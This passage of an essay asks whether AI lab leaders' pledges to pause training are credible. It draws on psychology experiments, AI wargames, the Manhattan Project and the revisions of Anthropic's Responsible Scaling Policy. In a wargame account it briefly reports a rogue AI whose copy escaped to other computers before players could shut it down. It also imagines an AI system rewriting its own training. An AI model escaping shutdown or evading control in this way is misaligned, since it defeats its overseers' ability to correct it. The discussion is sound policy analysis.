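More than a third of the women asked the interviewer why he wanted to know, but most of those who did waited until the end, when they had a chance to ask questions and had already answered all of his.

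Of the women who only imagined the interview, 27% expected to be angry and 2% expected to be afraid. Of those who sat through it, 16% said they were angry and 40% reported some fear. The more afraid a woman was, the less likely she was to challenge the interviewer, while anger made no detectable difference. Ordinary interview nerves do not explain the fear, because 25 other applicants who were asked equally odd but harmless questions, such as "Do people find you morbid?", were significantly less afraid.

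The real group was small, and unlike the imagining group, its members had applied for a job and presumably wanted it. That may explain part of the gap. But a chief executive deciding whether to stop training will also want something that stopping would put at risk, and may not be thinking about it when giving an interview about safety.

In another experiment, people overestimated how strongly they would feel about witnessing racism. *People overestimate their reactions to racism* (Yong, 2009) describes the study, by Kerry Kawakami of York University in Canada and colleagues. They recruited 120 volunteers, none of them black. Half sat in a room with a white actor and a black actor. The black actor bumped the white actor's knee on the way out, and the white actor then said nothing, made a racist remark, or used a racist slur. Afterwards, these volunteers chose one of the two actors as a partner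 for a word task. The other half only heard about these events and predicted how they would react.

Between 10% and 20% of people predicting their choice said they would choose the white actor, but 63% of those in the room did. If anything, they were more likely to choose him when he had used the slur than when he had said nothing. People who watched a video of the incident predicted no better. Of these, 17% expected to choose the white actor, while 73% of witnesses chose him. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Why racial prejudice persists*, 75% of those who read about the incident expected to choose the black actor, which leaves 25% for the white one, slightly above the 10% to 20% given here.

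People predicting their reaction to a racist remark expected to be very upset, but witnesses who heard one were no more distressed than those who heard none. Choosing a different partner would have had no downside and required no confrontation, so fear is a poor explanation for not doing so. The witnesses seem to have dismissed the remark. Kawakami, Karmali and Vaccarino (2019) reviewed the later work in *Confronting intergroup bias* and concluded that people often overestimate how much an act of prejudice will affect them.

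Amodei's "we would stop" depends on a loss of faith in safe AI. That loss might come not as a shock but through one more worrying test result in a year full of them, discussed between two other items at a meeting. The people deciding might then never feel the alarm that was supposed to make them stop.

### Tough opponents

The laboratory work closest to a race between companies is on negotiation. *From self-prediction to self-defeat* (Diekmann, Tenbrunsel and Galinsky, 2003) reports four studies of how people respond to a competitive opponent. In the first, negotiators predicted that they would be more competitive against a very competitive opponent than against a less competitive one.

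In the second and third studies, people negotiated, and those who expected a very competitive opponent became less competitive. They set lower reservation prices (the point at which they would rather walk away than agree), made less demanding counteroffers and ended up with worse deals. In the fourth study, the same people made predictions and then negotiated, and they still got their own behaviour wrong. This rules out the objection, raised by the experiments on orders and insults, that the people predicting and the people acting might have been different sorts of people.

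A negotiator who expects a tough opponent lowers her minimum price before the opponent makes any demand. She then concedes more and gets a poor deal, which will look to her like proof that the opponent was as tough as she feared. Diekmann, Tenbrunsel and Galinsky call this a self-fulfilling effect. It could happen even if the opponent never planned to be tough.

The threshold in an if-then commitment is like a reservation price because it marks the point beyond which a company says it would rather stop. Program on Negotiation's *Protecting Yourself from Competitive Expectations* advises negotiators to base their reservation price only on their best alternative to a deal, because the opponent's demands have no bearing on it. Similarly, a rival's recklessness does not make a lab's own model any safer. The negotiation studies suggest that a lab that expects reckless rivals may relax its threshold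 anyway, possibly before they do anything reckless.

One problem with applying this result to AI lab leaders is that a rival's lead may be a sound reason to change plans, like the marathon runner's injured ankle. In the negotiation studies, by contrast, the opponent's manner did not change what the deal was worth.

It also isn't obvious what "giving in" would mean in a race. People in a negotiation concede because they are afraid of ending up with no deal. A lab in a race is afraid of falling behind, and it can relieve that fear by speeding up. So the studies probably show that people abandon their limits in whichever direction relieves the pressure, which for a lab means taking more risk. If giving in meant conceding to a rival, as it did for the negotiators, the studies would instead predict that executives who talk about winning will turn out to be meeker than they sound and slow down,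 which would be good for safety. The prediction of more risk is an inference, and no experiment has tested it on anything like an AI company.

Program on Negotiation's *Negotiation Techniques* cites research by Gerben van Kleef of the University of Amsterdam suggesting that powerful negotiators are less affected by competitive opponents and act more as they predicted they would. If the same holds for companies, a lab with a comfortable lead and plenty of money should be easier to predict from its statements than one that is struggling to catch up. A promise it makes while ahead may stop being a good guide once it loses the lead.

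### What the imagined scene leaves out

Diekmann and others think that people predicting their own behaviour focus on the offence and the proper response to it, and forget what else they will want at the time. In *Double Victimization in the Workplace* (2013), Diekmann, Sillito Walker and colleagues asked 18 people what would motivate them in Woodzicka and LaFrance's interview. Only four mentioned getting the job, and two mentioned getting along with others.

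They then asked 59 female business students to predict their reactions to the same interview, on a scale from 1 (not at all likely) to 5 (extremely likely). About two-thirds of the students first spent two minutes thinking about how important it was to get the job, or to get along with people. These students rated themselves less likely to walk out (around 2.6 or 2.7, compared with 3.9 for the rest) and less likely to tell the interviewer it was none of his business (3.4 or 3.0, compared with 4.1). Their ratings for reporting him were also lower, but not by enough to rule out chance.

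So a forgotten motive explains part of the error, and a two-minute exercise can remove some of it. Much of the error remains, since none of the real applicants walked out. An interviewer who wanted a better forecast from a lab leader could use the same technique: first ask what the company would lose by pausing, and then ask whether it would pause.

The same research found that people who predicted more confrontation for themselves judged a woman who had answered all three questions more harshly. They were less willing to recommend her for the job or to work with her. Outsiders who are sure they would have resigned from an AI company may similarly judge those who stayed more harshly.

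*The Ethical Mirage* (Tenbrunsel and colleagues, 2010) offers a broader explanation. It describes people as having a "should" self, concerned with how they ought to behave, and a "want" self, concerned with what they would like right now. People predict their behaviour with the "should" self but choose with the "want" self, often without noticing that the choice has a moral side, because by then it looks like a question of business or etiquette. Afterwards the "should" self takes over again, and they remember their behaviour as better than it was. These flattering memories, like the misreadings of past feelings that Nordgren found, would help explain why experience does not make people's predictions humbler.

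This theory fits the experiments on orders and insults well, perhaps too well. We can tell which self is in charge only from what the person did, so the theory is hard to disprove. It also implies that people will always make flattering predictions about themselves. Diekmann's account is easier to test because it specifies which motives people leave out of their predictions and what should happen when they are reminded of them.

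People can also make the opposite mistake about motives. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* reports research by Dungan, Young and Waytz, which found that concern for others and loyalty were the two key factors distinguishing employees who report wrongdoing. Participants expected organisational factors to matter much more than they appeared to, and underrated the moral ones. The research relied on surveys, though, and people who remember their own conduct too kindly may also remember their motives as nobler than they were.

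### When people behave better than they predicted

Rimma Teper, Michael Inzlicht and Elizabeth Page-Gould (2011) got a result that the theory of the two selves does not predict. In *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, they gave students in Toronto a maths test on a computer and warned them that, because of a software fault, pressing the space bar would reveal the answer. Other students read about the situation and predicted how often they would press it. The students who took the test cheated less than the other students predicted they themselves would.

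Sensors recorded the students' heartbeat, breathing and sweating. Students facing the real temptation were more agitated than those imagining it, and this difference statistically accounted for much of the difference in cheating. Once again, people had failed to imagine what they would feel. But here the feeling was presumably something like guilt or nervousness about cheating, and it made the students who felt it more honest.

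A related experiment by Teper and Inzlicht, published the same year, varied what students had to do to cheat. More of them cheated when the answer would appear unless they pressed a key to prevent it. In a second test, more students volunteered to help a fellow student with a disability when they had to answer yes or no than when they could move on to the next page without answering. People seem to find it much easier to let something wrong happen than to actively do it.

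Dries Bostyn and colleagues (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested a version of the trolley problem with students at Ghent University in Belgium. The students stood in front of two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. They learned that a machine was about to give the five mice a very painful shock, and that pressing a button would send it to the single mouse instead. (No mouse received a shock.) Of 83 students who only read about the set-up, 66% said they would press the button, while 84% of the 192 who faced it did. Moral theories disagree about whether pressing the button is better, so what people say they would do can differ greatly from what they do without making them look better or worse.

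Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) are sometimes cited alongside these two studies, but their result points the other way. In *What We Say and What We Do*, they let people keep a sum of money or give some of it up to spare another person painful electric shocks. When the money and shocks were real, people kept more than those answering a hypothetical version said they would. In a second study, the researchers gradually added detail to the hypothetical version, including what participants stood to gain, and the answers moved closer to real behaviour. This fits Diekmann's account well, since people leave out less when they have fewer details to fill in for themselves.

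### Which way the error runs

In most of these experiments, the real situation contained a pressure that the description didn't convey, and behaviour moved in the direction of that pressure. Fear of the interviewer kept the applicants quiet, real money made people greedier, and nerves kept students from cheating. In Kawakami's study the error was reversed, because people expected their own outrage to influence them and then didn't feel it. Together, the experiments don't support a general rule that people are worse than they think.

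A forecaster may not know in advance which pressure the speaker has left out. One useful clue is what happens if the person does nothing. In Milgram's laboratory, the Amsterdam and Palermo studies and the job interview, it was easy to go along with someone, and doing right meant interrupting him. People greatly overestimated how many would interrupt. In Toronto, cheating took a deliberate act, and people overestimated cheating too. Diekmann and colleagues observe that people generally predict more action than they take. The mice are an exception, since more people acted than predicted. But nobody in that room would have been offended, and pressing the button was the only way to spare the five mice.

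At a frontier lab, continuing is usually easier than stopping. Training runs are planned and paid for months ahead, and a leader who wanted to stop one would have to disappoint colleagues, investors and customers in person. Stopping is therefore the kind of action people tend to overpredict, even when they sincerely say "we would stop". Executives may well keep a promise such as "we will never falsify a safety test" at least as reliably as they say they will, because breaking it takes a deliberate and shameful act.

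The same commitment can therefore be more or less credible depending on the procedure for carrying it out. If training continues unless somebody objects, the obedience experiments are the better guide. If training halts until a named executive signs a statement that the safeguards work, continuing in bad faith requires a lie, so the cheating experiment becomes more relevant, although signing can become a formality after many models.

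In the Palermo study, 76% of participants refused when two other students (both accomplices) had refused in front of them, compared with 21% of those who were alone with the researcher. Merely hearing that an earlier student had refused made little difference, with 26% refusing. Some of the refusals were not very principled. One student admitted wanting to write the message, but the other two students had been against it. When the researcher announced that writing it would also mean attending a series of long meetings, 59% refused, at least one of them because of the meetings.

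A forecaster should therefore want to know what the people around a leader think, as well as what the leader thinks. If two of Anthropic's founders objected early, in the same room, that might influence the decision more than anything any of them has written. News that a rival has paused might have less influence than one would hope. Peers can also push a leader to continue, as in Milgram's 92% result, so a founder who privately wants to stop could easily go along if the first two people to speak want to continue. Leaders are more likely to keep a commitment if breaking it would also be a nuisance.

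### From students to chief executives

Most of the participants were students or of student age and met a stranger once, whereas a chief executive is used to refusing requests. The obedience experiments apply least well to leaders, because leaders give the orders. They are a better guide to what an engineer will do when a manager asks for a reassuring paragraph about a model. Leaders face pressure from investors, rivals and governments, and only the negotiation studies come close to reproducing it.

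The low stakes in these studies make it hard to say how large the error would be in a boardroom. If a student can't refuse a stranger when refusing has no consequences, a leader who could lose a company may find it even harder to refuse. But the harm in these studies was also small or doubtful, and a leader who believed that a model might kill people would have a far stronger reason to act than the participants in Palermo had. With higher stakes on both sides, the error could be larger, smaller or about the same. The figures of 86% and 21% are therefore no better than those from the dancing experiment for converting what leaders say into a forecast of what they will do.

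Most of the people in these experiments who failed to act had also never said that they would. The Palermo students who wrote the message had not said they would refuse, because the predictions came from a different group. Amodei, however, has made his statement in public, and going back on it would embarrass him. Even a private prediction may make people more likely to do what they predicted. In *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987) telephoned students shortly before an election and asked whether they would vote. The students overestimated how likely they were to vote, judging by turnout among people who had not been asked, but making the prediction raised their own turnout. A larger test by Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich (2003) found no such effect, so it may be weak or absent. Voting is also easier, quicker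 and more popular than stopping a training run, so any effect may not carry over.

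## Situations nobody has been in before

A lab leader may have to make a choice nobody has faced before, with little guidance from their own memory or from similar past cases. Voters, by contrast, know what an election is like, and a pollster who doubts their promises to vote can look up turnout in the last one.

Suppose the head of research tells a chief executive that the company's AI system can now improve itself without human researchers. For the past month it has proposed changes to its own training, tested them and kept the ones that worked, while staff read the summaries. The executive could let this continue, slow it down until people can check each step, or stop it. She doesn't know how fast the system will improve, or whether last year's safety tests still apply now that the system has rebuilt itself. A rival may have reached the same point last week. Nobody has been in her position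 before, so she can't ask anyone how they handled it.

She may also be perfectly calm, so this problem is different from the hot-cold empathy gap. Childbirth, by contrast, is intensely painful, but a pregnant woman can ask her mother about it, and a midwife can tell her how many patients change their minds about anaesthesia. Researchers can measure the error that emotion causes in such predictions and correct the next person's prediction, but only if some people have already faced the situation.

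Few choices are entirely unprecedented. A lab leader has probably delayed a product before, and companies in other industries have halted dangerous work. The hard part is deciding which of these cases are similar enough to learn from.

### Experiences that change what people value

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences change what people value in ways they cannot know beforehand. In *The Transformative Experience* (Paul, 2014), a talk, she imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire, of a modern kind that drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. The vampire gains immortality, speed and strength but has to live as an undead monster. All your friends and relatives have already done it, and they tell you it is the best thing ever. Paul thinks that having a child or going to war can pose the same problem. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

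1. To choose rationally, a person estimates how likely each outcome is and how much she would value it, and takes the option with the highest expected value.
2. In major choices about her own life, the value of an outcome depends largely on what living through it would be like for her.
3. Some experiences are so new in kind that nobody can know what they are like without having them.
4. Some of these experiences also change a person's core preferences.
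5. She therefore cannot say beforehand how much she would value the outcome, or whether to judge it by the preferences she has now or by those she would have afterwards.
6. So she cannot choose rationally by imagining each future and picking the one she likes best.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives first love as an example of an experience that teaches people something they could not have learned any other way and tends to reshape what they care about.

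The main objection is that testimony and statistics can supply the missing knowledge. Someone who is unsure about having children can ask parents, or look up surveys of how satisfied parents are. Paul replies that a person who chooses this way stops making decisions about her own life from her own point of view. That may matter a good deal to her, but a forecaster can ignore it and use the survey.

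The vampires' testimony has another weakness that matters for forecasting. It comes from people who have already changed, so it shows that they like the result but not whether their former selves would have approved. A lab leader makes a commitment before the change and decides whether to keep it afterward, as the person she has become. After watching a system do ten years of medical research in a month, she might sincerely conclude that stopping it would be monstrous.

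The executive on that Tuesday has no testimony to rely on, but two other versions of the objection don't need any. *Expecting the Unexpected* defends the view that a new experience usually resembles familiar ones, and that people can often use this partial knowledge to estimate how desirable it would be. Sharadin, in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, argues that other facts about an experience and facts about the person together determine what it feels like, and that people can learn those facts. Someone who has never tasted durian can learn that it is creamy and smells terrible, and she already knows how she feels about strong cheese.

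The executive likewise knows how she has treated bad news from her researchers, and whether she has ever given up revenue because of it. That is evidence about how she would act, so "nobody can know" is too strong. But its value depends on how closely those occasions resemble this one, and people who disagree about AI risk tend to disagree about how close the resemblance is.

One part of Paul's argument also fits lab leaders badly. Whether to stop training is mostly a question about what might happen to other people, and only slightly about what the experience would be like for the executive. She can oppose mass death without knowing what making the decision will feel like, so the argument gives little reason to think she couldn't choose rationally. Paul's claim that an experience can change someone's core preferences still applies, but the examples don't show how often that happens or how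 large the change is.

### How much people expect to change

Psychologists have tried to measure whether people predict such changes. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some how much they had changed over the past ten years and others how much they expected to change over the next ten. They compared, for instance, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds, since both concern the same decade of life.

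About 7,500 people answered questions about their personality, 2,700 about their basic values and 7,100 about favourites such as food, music and their best friend. In each group, people of all ages reported more change over the past ten years than people ten years younger predicted for the next ten. In a study of 170 people, participants would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite musician in ten years' time, 61% more than the $80 they would pay to see their favourite of ten years ago perform now. Quoidbach and colleagues interpret the difference as the amount people would overpay because they overestimate how long a taste will last.

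In *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, Jarrett (2013) objected that the study relies on people's memories of their past selves and has no data on how much they really changed. If people exaggerate how different they used to be, a gap between remembered and predicted change could appear even if their predictions are accurate. Quoidbach and colleagues partly answered this for personality by comparing their figures with an American survey that tested the same adults twice, about a decade apart. The measured change was larger than the change people predicted. However, some of the measured change could be test error, because two imperfect tests will give somewhat different results even for someone who has not changed.

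Berreby reports an objection from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg that applies to the questions about favourites. If each of your five favourites has a 40% chance of changing within ten years, your best guess about each one is that it will stay the same. But the chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. So people who don't predict any specific change may still expect to change somehow. By Berreby's account, only the personality study compared like with like.

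The sample was also unusual. According to Quoidbach and colleagues' entry in a data archive, most participants came through the website of a French television show, and those in the concert study came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay.

The illusion is probably real for personality, but its size is uncertain. It gives forecasters a reason to trust a leader a little less when she says her values will last, particularly if the decisive moment is years away, but it doesn't show which way she will change. It also concerns ordinary ageing, and someone can stop liking jazz, make new friends and become more conscientious without changing her mind about whether to risk other people's lives.

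### AI wargames

People can at least act out situations that nobody has experienced. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build "radically transformative AI", with two teams playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn represents two years. Every team secretly chooses a couple of policy actions and decides what research to fund, and then a facilitator works out the results. If a team deploys its transformative AI, a dice roll helps determine whether the system is safe.

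*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what the three lead facilitators learned from 43 games between 2020 and 2024. No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team that choice in almost all the games. Many of the players had a background in AI safety. Players in company roles also behaved in a way that Gruetzemacher and colleagues call hypocritical, spending a good deal of time lecturing the governments about the importance of safety and then cutting corners as the end of the game approached.

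In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator then secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one defected, typically a team with a lot of research capacity. In one example, the Microsoft team signs a treaty against advancing the frontier until all the safety research is complete, but secretly continues to advance it.

The record of no delays in about 40 games is better evidence about this game than about companies, because the games shared a set of rules and a small group of facilitators. If the games had been independent, a true rate of delay above roughly 7% would very probably have produced at least one delay. The record also relies on the facilitators' memories, though they would probably remember an exception.

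The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Lifland writes for, runs a similar exercise. It starts in a fictional April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen a copy. The group had run over 30 versions when it described the game, with players including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most runs ended in superintelligence. Neither the group nor Gruetzemacher and colleagues report how often the players running a company kept a safety commitment. The closest thing to a rate is the absence of delays in Intelligence Rising.

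Players do sometimes stop. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* is a participant's account of an exercise in Washington based on the same scenario. The AI went conspicuously rogue, and the players took a few months to shut it down internationally by unplugging all the servers. By then a copy had escaped to a few other computers, and the players lost. Unlike the executive on that Tuesday, they had an unmistakable warning.

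In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly examined the records of 26 wargames that American officials and experts played during the Cold War. He found that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even though nobody would have been hurt, which is evidence against a general rule that people are reckless in games because the harm isn't real. However, those players could hold back by doing nothing, whereas a company in an AI race has to interrupt something to hold back, as in the experiments on orders and insults. Both sets of games may therefore reflect the same reluctance to act.

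Intelligence Rising still has features that discourage delay. The game takes about four hours, and players who have spent hours racing to build a machine presumably want to see what it does. A company that waits may also let a rival win, since Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the contest as implicitly zero-sum. The game's purposes include raising awareness of catastrophic risk.

The players are also acting. Someone playing a chief executive does what she thinks a chief executive would do, so the results partly reflect how people who know about AI expect companies to behave. They are a kind of outside forecast, and a fairly well-informed one, since CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, mentions sessions at leading AI laboratories on its *Intelligence Rising* page. But the forecast is about a type of person, and Amodei may not be typical.

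Matlin (2026), in *Position*, says that wargames in which language models play or referee can serve as stress tests, which expose failures, but not as safety cases, which are auditable arguments that something is safe enough to rely on. The same reasoning applies to human players. If a company in a game signs a treaty and cheats, we learn one way a real treaty could fail, but a game in which everybody keeps their word is poor evidence that real companies will. Matlin also warns that whoever rules on the players' moves decides what counts as real in the game. In Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, a player recalls rolling dice to find out what values his AI character had. Real executives would have to work out an AI's values from ambiguous tests, and we can't learn from the game how well they would do it.

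The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped design crisis games during the Cold War, pointed out that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. A game with several teams helps because one team can surprise another, but it can't include events that nobody in the room thinks of.

The most informative game for a forecaster would have real lab leaders play themselves, with half of them publicly promising beforehand to stop. Existing exercises differ from this. Players in RAND's "Day After AGI" series act as senior members of the US government. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, October 2026) reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately gaming out a public and political backlash after an AI catastrophe. That may prepare them for the aftermath, but they would have to choose whether to stop before the catastrophe.

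### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project had the real stakes that games lack. Its scientists built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War. Many of them, including refugees from Hitler, joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. Nobody had built such a weapon before, so they had no experience of deciding whether to finish one.

In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat recalls that he found the idea of the atomic bomb abhorrent, but persuaded himself that the Allies needed one to deter Hitler from using his. He arrived at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapon, in early 1944. That March, by his account, he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat learned late that year that the Germans had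 abandoned their bomb programme, he asked to leave, and he left on Christmas Eve.

Historians usually describe Joseph Rotblat as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, work at Los Alamos went faster than ever. The first test took place on 16 July, and the United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks later.

Rotblat thought the most common reason for staying was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and put off the debate about using the bomb until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers. He considered these people a conscientious minority, and thought most of the scientists were content to let others decide.

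Richard Feynman, who stayed, told the BBC in 1981 that he had joined the Manhattan Project because of the German danger, but that when Germany was defeated it never crossed his mind to reconsider. "I simply didn't think," he said. Robert Wilson also stayed, though he had cared enough about what the bomb would mean for civilisation to organise a meeting about it at Los Alamos. In the documentary *The Day After Trinity*, he said that he would like to think he would have walked away after the German defeat, and could not understand why he hadn't. Leaving, he said, "simply was not in the air". Both men were speaking decades later, but people who revise their own past usually do so to look better, and these accounts are unflattering.

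Saying "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" assumes that someone will notice when the belief has changed. Wilson and Feynman must have known that Germany had fallen, yet they did not connect it with their own reason for working on the bomb. It will probably be harder to notice when an AI company's reasons for continuing no longer hold. If Chinese developers fell far behind, Amodei's argument about authoritarian states would weaken, but the Manhattan Project suggests that the work could continue anyway while people found other reasons for it.

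The comparison has limits. Few of the scientists had promised to leave if the German threat disappeared, so most of them broke no commitment by staying. The war with Japan was still going on in 1945, and ending it was a serious reason to continue, whatever one thinks of how the United States used the bomb. The scientists also worked for a government at war, under military secrecy. Security officers suspected Rotblat of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife in Poland, which was also true. Wilson said decades later that he had not known of anybody who left, so secrecy had hidden the one example that might have led others to consider leaving.

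In 1942 the physicist James Franck joined the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory on the condition that he could put his views on using the bomb to senior officials if the United States got one first. He did so in June 1945, in a report that argued against a surprise attack on Japan. The government ignored the report, but Franck had done what he said he would. He had committed only to speaking, which was much easier for him than leaving would have been.

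Rotblat would have been hard to pick out in advance as someone who would leave Los Alamos, since so many people there gave the German bomb as their reason for working on the project. He did have a post in Liverpool to go back to, though, and he had heard Groves's remark. In his essay he wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if something similar happened again.

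## When rivals press: safety commitments in a commercial race

Anthropic said in writing, and in some detail, what would make it stop, which few of the scientists at Los Alamos had ever done. It then withdrew the commitment before it had to act on it. The documents it published during that period show how a lab can drop a demanding safety commitment without anybody facing a crisis.

### The rule as Anthropic wrote it

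In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause training before a model's capability level outstrips the Containment Measures" it had in place. These were precautions for a model that would be dangerous merely to possess, and at that stage they mostly consisted of security against theft. Anthropic also promised not to release a finished model until protections against misuse were ready.

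Both promises are if-then commitments. The "if" is a model reaching one of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which the company adapted from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The "then" is the set of safeguards attached to that level. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths, or if it completed half the tasks in a test for early signs that it could replicate on its own. Anthropic promised to define level 4 before training a level 3 model.

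Staff would test a model every three months, and each time its effective compute (roughly, the computing power used to train it, adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. They would set the test thresholds well below the point of danger, so that a model that passed one round could not become dangerous before the next. If a model reached a threshold and the next level's safeguards were ready, staff would switch them on and continue. Otherwise they would stop training and find out whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, they could write a better one, update the policy and resume training. If it hadn't, training would stay stopped until the safeguards existed. If a model was already past the danger threshold, staff would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and senior managers would consider deleting them.

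Training would stop by default if a model tripped a test, so nobody would have to object. People in the experiments on orders and insults had often failed to object. The weakness was that Anthropic itself would decide whether the test had been too cautious.

The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it ruled out treating rivals' dangerous models as a reason to accept danger from its own. Anthropic could imagine loosening the rules substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, described the company as "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

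### Two years under the rule

Anthropic kept to the rule reasonably well while that required only small or moderate sacrifices. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the rule and admitted a few lapses. One round of tests had finished three days late, and the tests in one area were not designed to show the promised safety margin. The company judged the resulting risk minimal. It then extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the numerical margin, arguing that rushed tests were worse and that nobody could yet calculate such margins with confidence. Those are fair reasons, but in both cases Anthropic changed the rule to fit its practice.

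The serious test so far came in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer rule out that its models would help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. It switched on the level 3 safeguards as a precaution. These included programs called classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers. In Anthropic (2026), its own account of the policy's history, the company credits the rule with pushing it to build better classifiers, but also describes the cost of level 3 as reasonable. In the same month that it switched on the safeguards, it narrowed the level 3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the threats in question did not depend on such theft.

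When a threshold came close, Anthropic spent money and effort on safeguards that it might otherwise have neglected. The safeguards were ready in time, so it never had to choose between pausing and breaking its commitment.

The next thresholds looked much worse. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it dropped the pause rule, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, defined as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It added that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

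### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It argues mainly that the risk to the world depends on every developer, so if one company pauses while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It moved the demanding safeguards into the second group, writing that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

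The company gave three further reasons in its announcement: its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model was dangerous, American politics had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards planned for later levels. It cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

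The clearest outside account is Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. They list the pause commitment and the ladder of safety levels among what Anthropic removed. Anthropic also turned its commitment to security that could keep state-backed hackers from stealing its models into a recommendation for the industry. It kept the level 3 protections already in place, the officer responsible for the policy, and a channel for staff to report violations anonymously.

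In exchange, Anthropic agreed to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it is going ahead. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Anthropic must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments.

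Anthropic appears to be keeping these duties. Its *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August and covers threats including misaligned models. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on 6 October the company met a goal due in January 2027 by building an internal method of finding weaknesses in its classifiers that did at least as well as all the outsiders it paid to look for them. But Anthropic chooses goals it considers ambitious and achievable. Meeting them is evidence of competence and some seriousness, but it doesn't reveal much about whether the company would make a sacrifice that nobody had judged achievable beforehand.

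### What is left of the promise to pause

An appendix to version 3.0 contains the remaining commitments to delay. They apply only to "highly capable" models, which at first meant models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

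The appendix does not cover the situation that worries people most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, and Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case. Even in the situations it does cover, applying the appendix requires good information about what rivals are doing in private, which Anthropic concedes it will often lack.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards, which it could relax if rivals were lax. Under its new policy, it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do so or if it is clearly ahead. Both policies could in principle lead to the same safeguards, but a company that doesn't know what its rivals are doing can now continue where it would previously have had to pause.

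Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February:

| Version | Date | Main change relevant to pausing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises to pause if safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Keeps the promise but widens the exception for careless rivals |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops the promise to define each safety level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrows the level 3 security standard |
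| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause and makes delays depend on rivals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | States that Anthropic is still free to pause; clarifies the threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the threshold for automated AI research again |

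In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations the appendix does not cover. That version was still current when the company last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026. A promise to consider pausing is better than no promise, but outsiders could not check whether Anthropic had kept it.

The promises to delay depend on the threshold for automated AI research, because that threshold now also defines a "highly capable" model. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress speeds up to at least double the previous rate, probably because AI is doing the research. In the company's example, models would normally scale up ninefold in a year, so doubling the rate would mean about 81-fold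 growth (9 × 9), or two years' growth in one.

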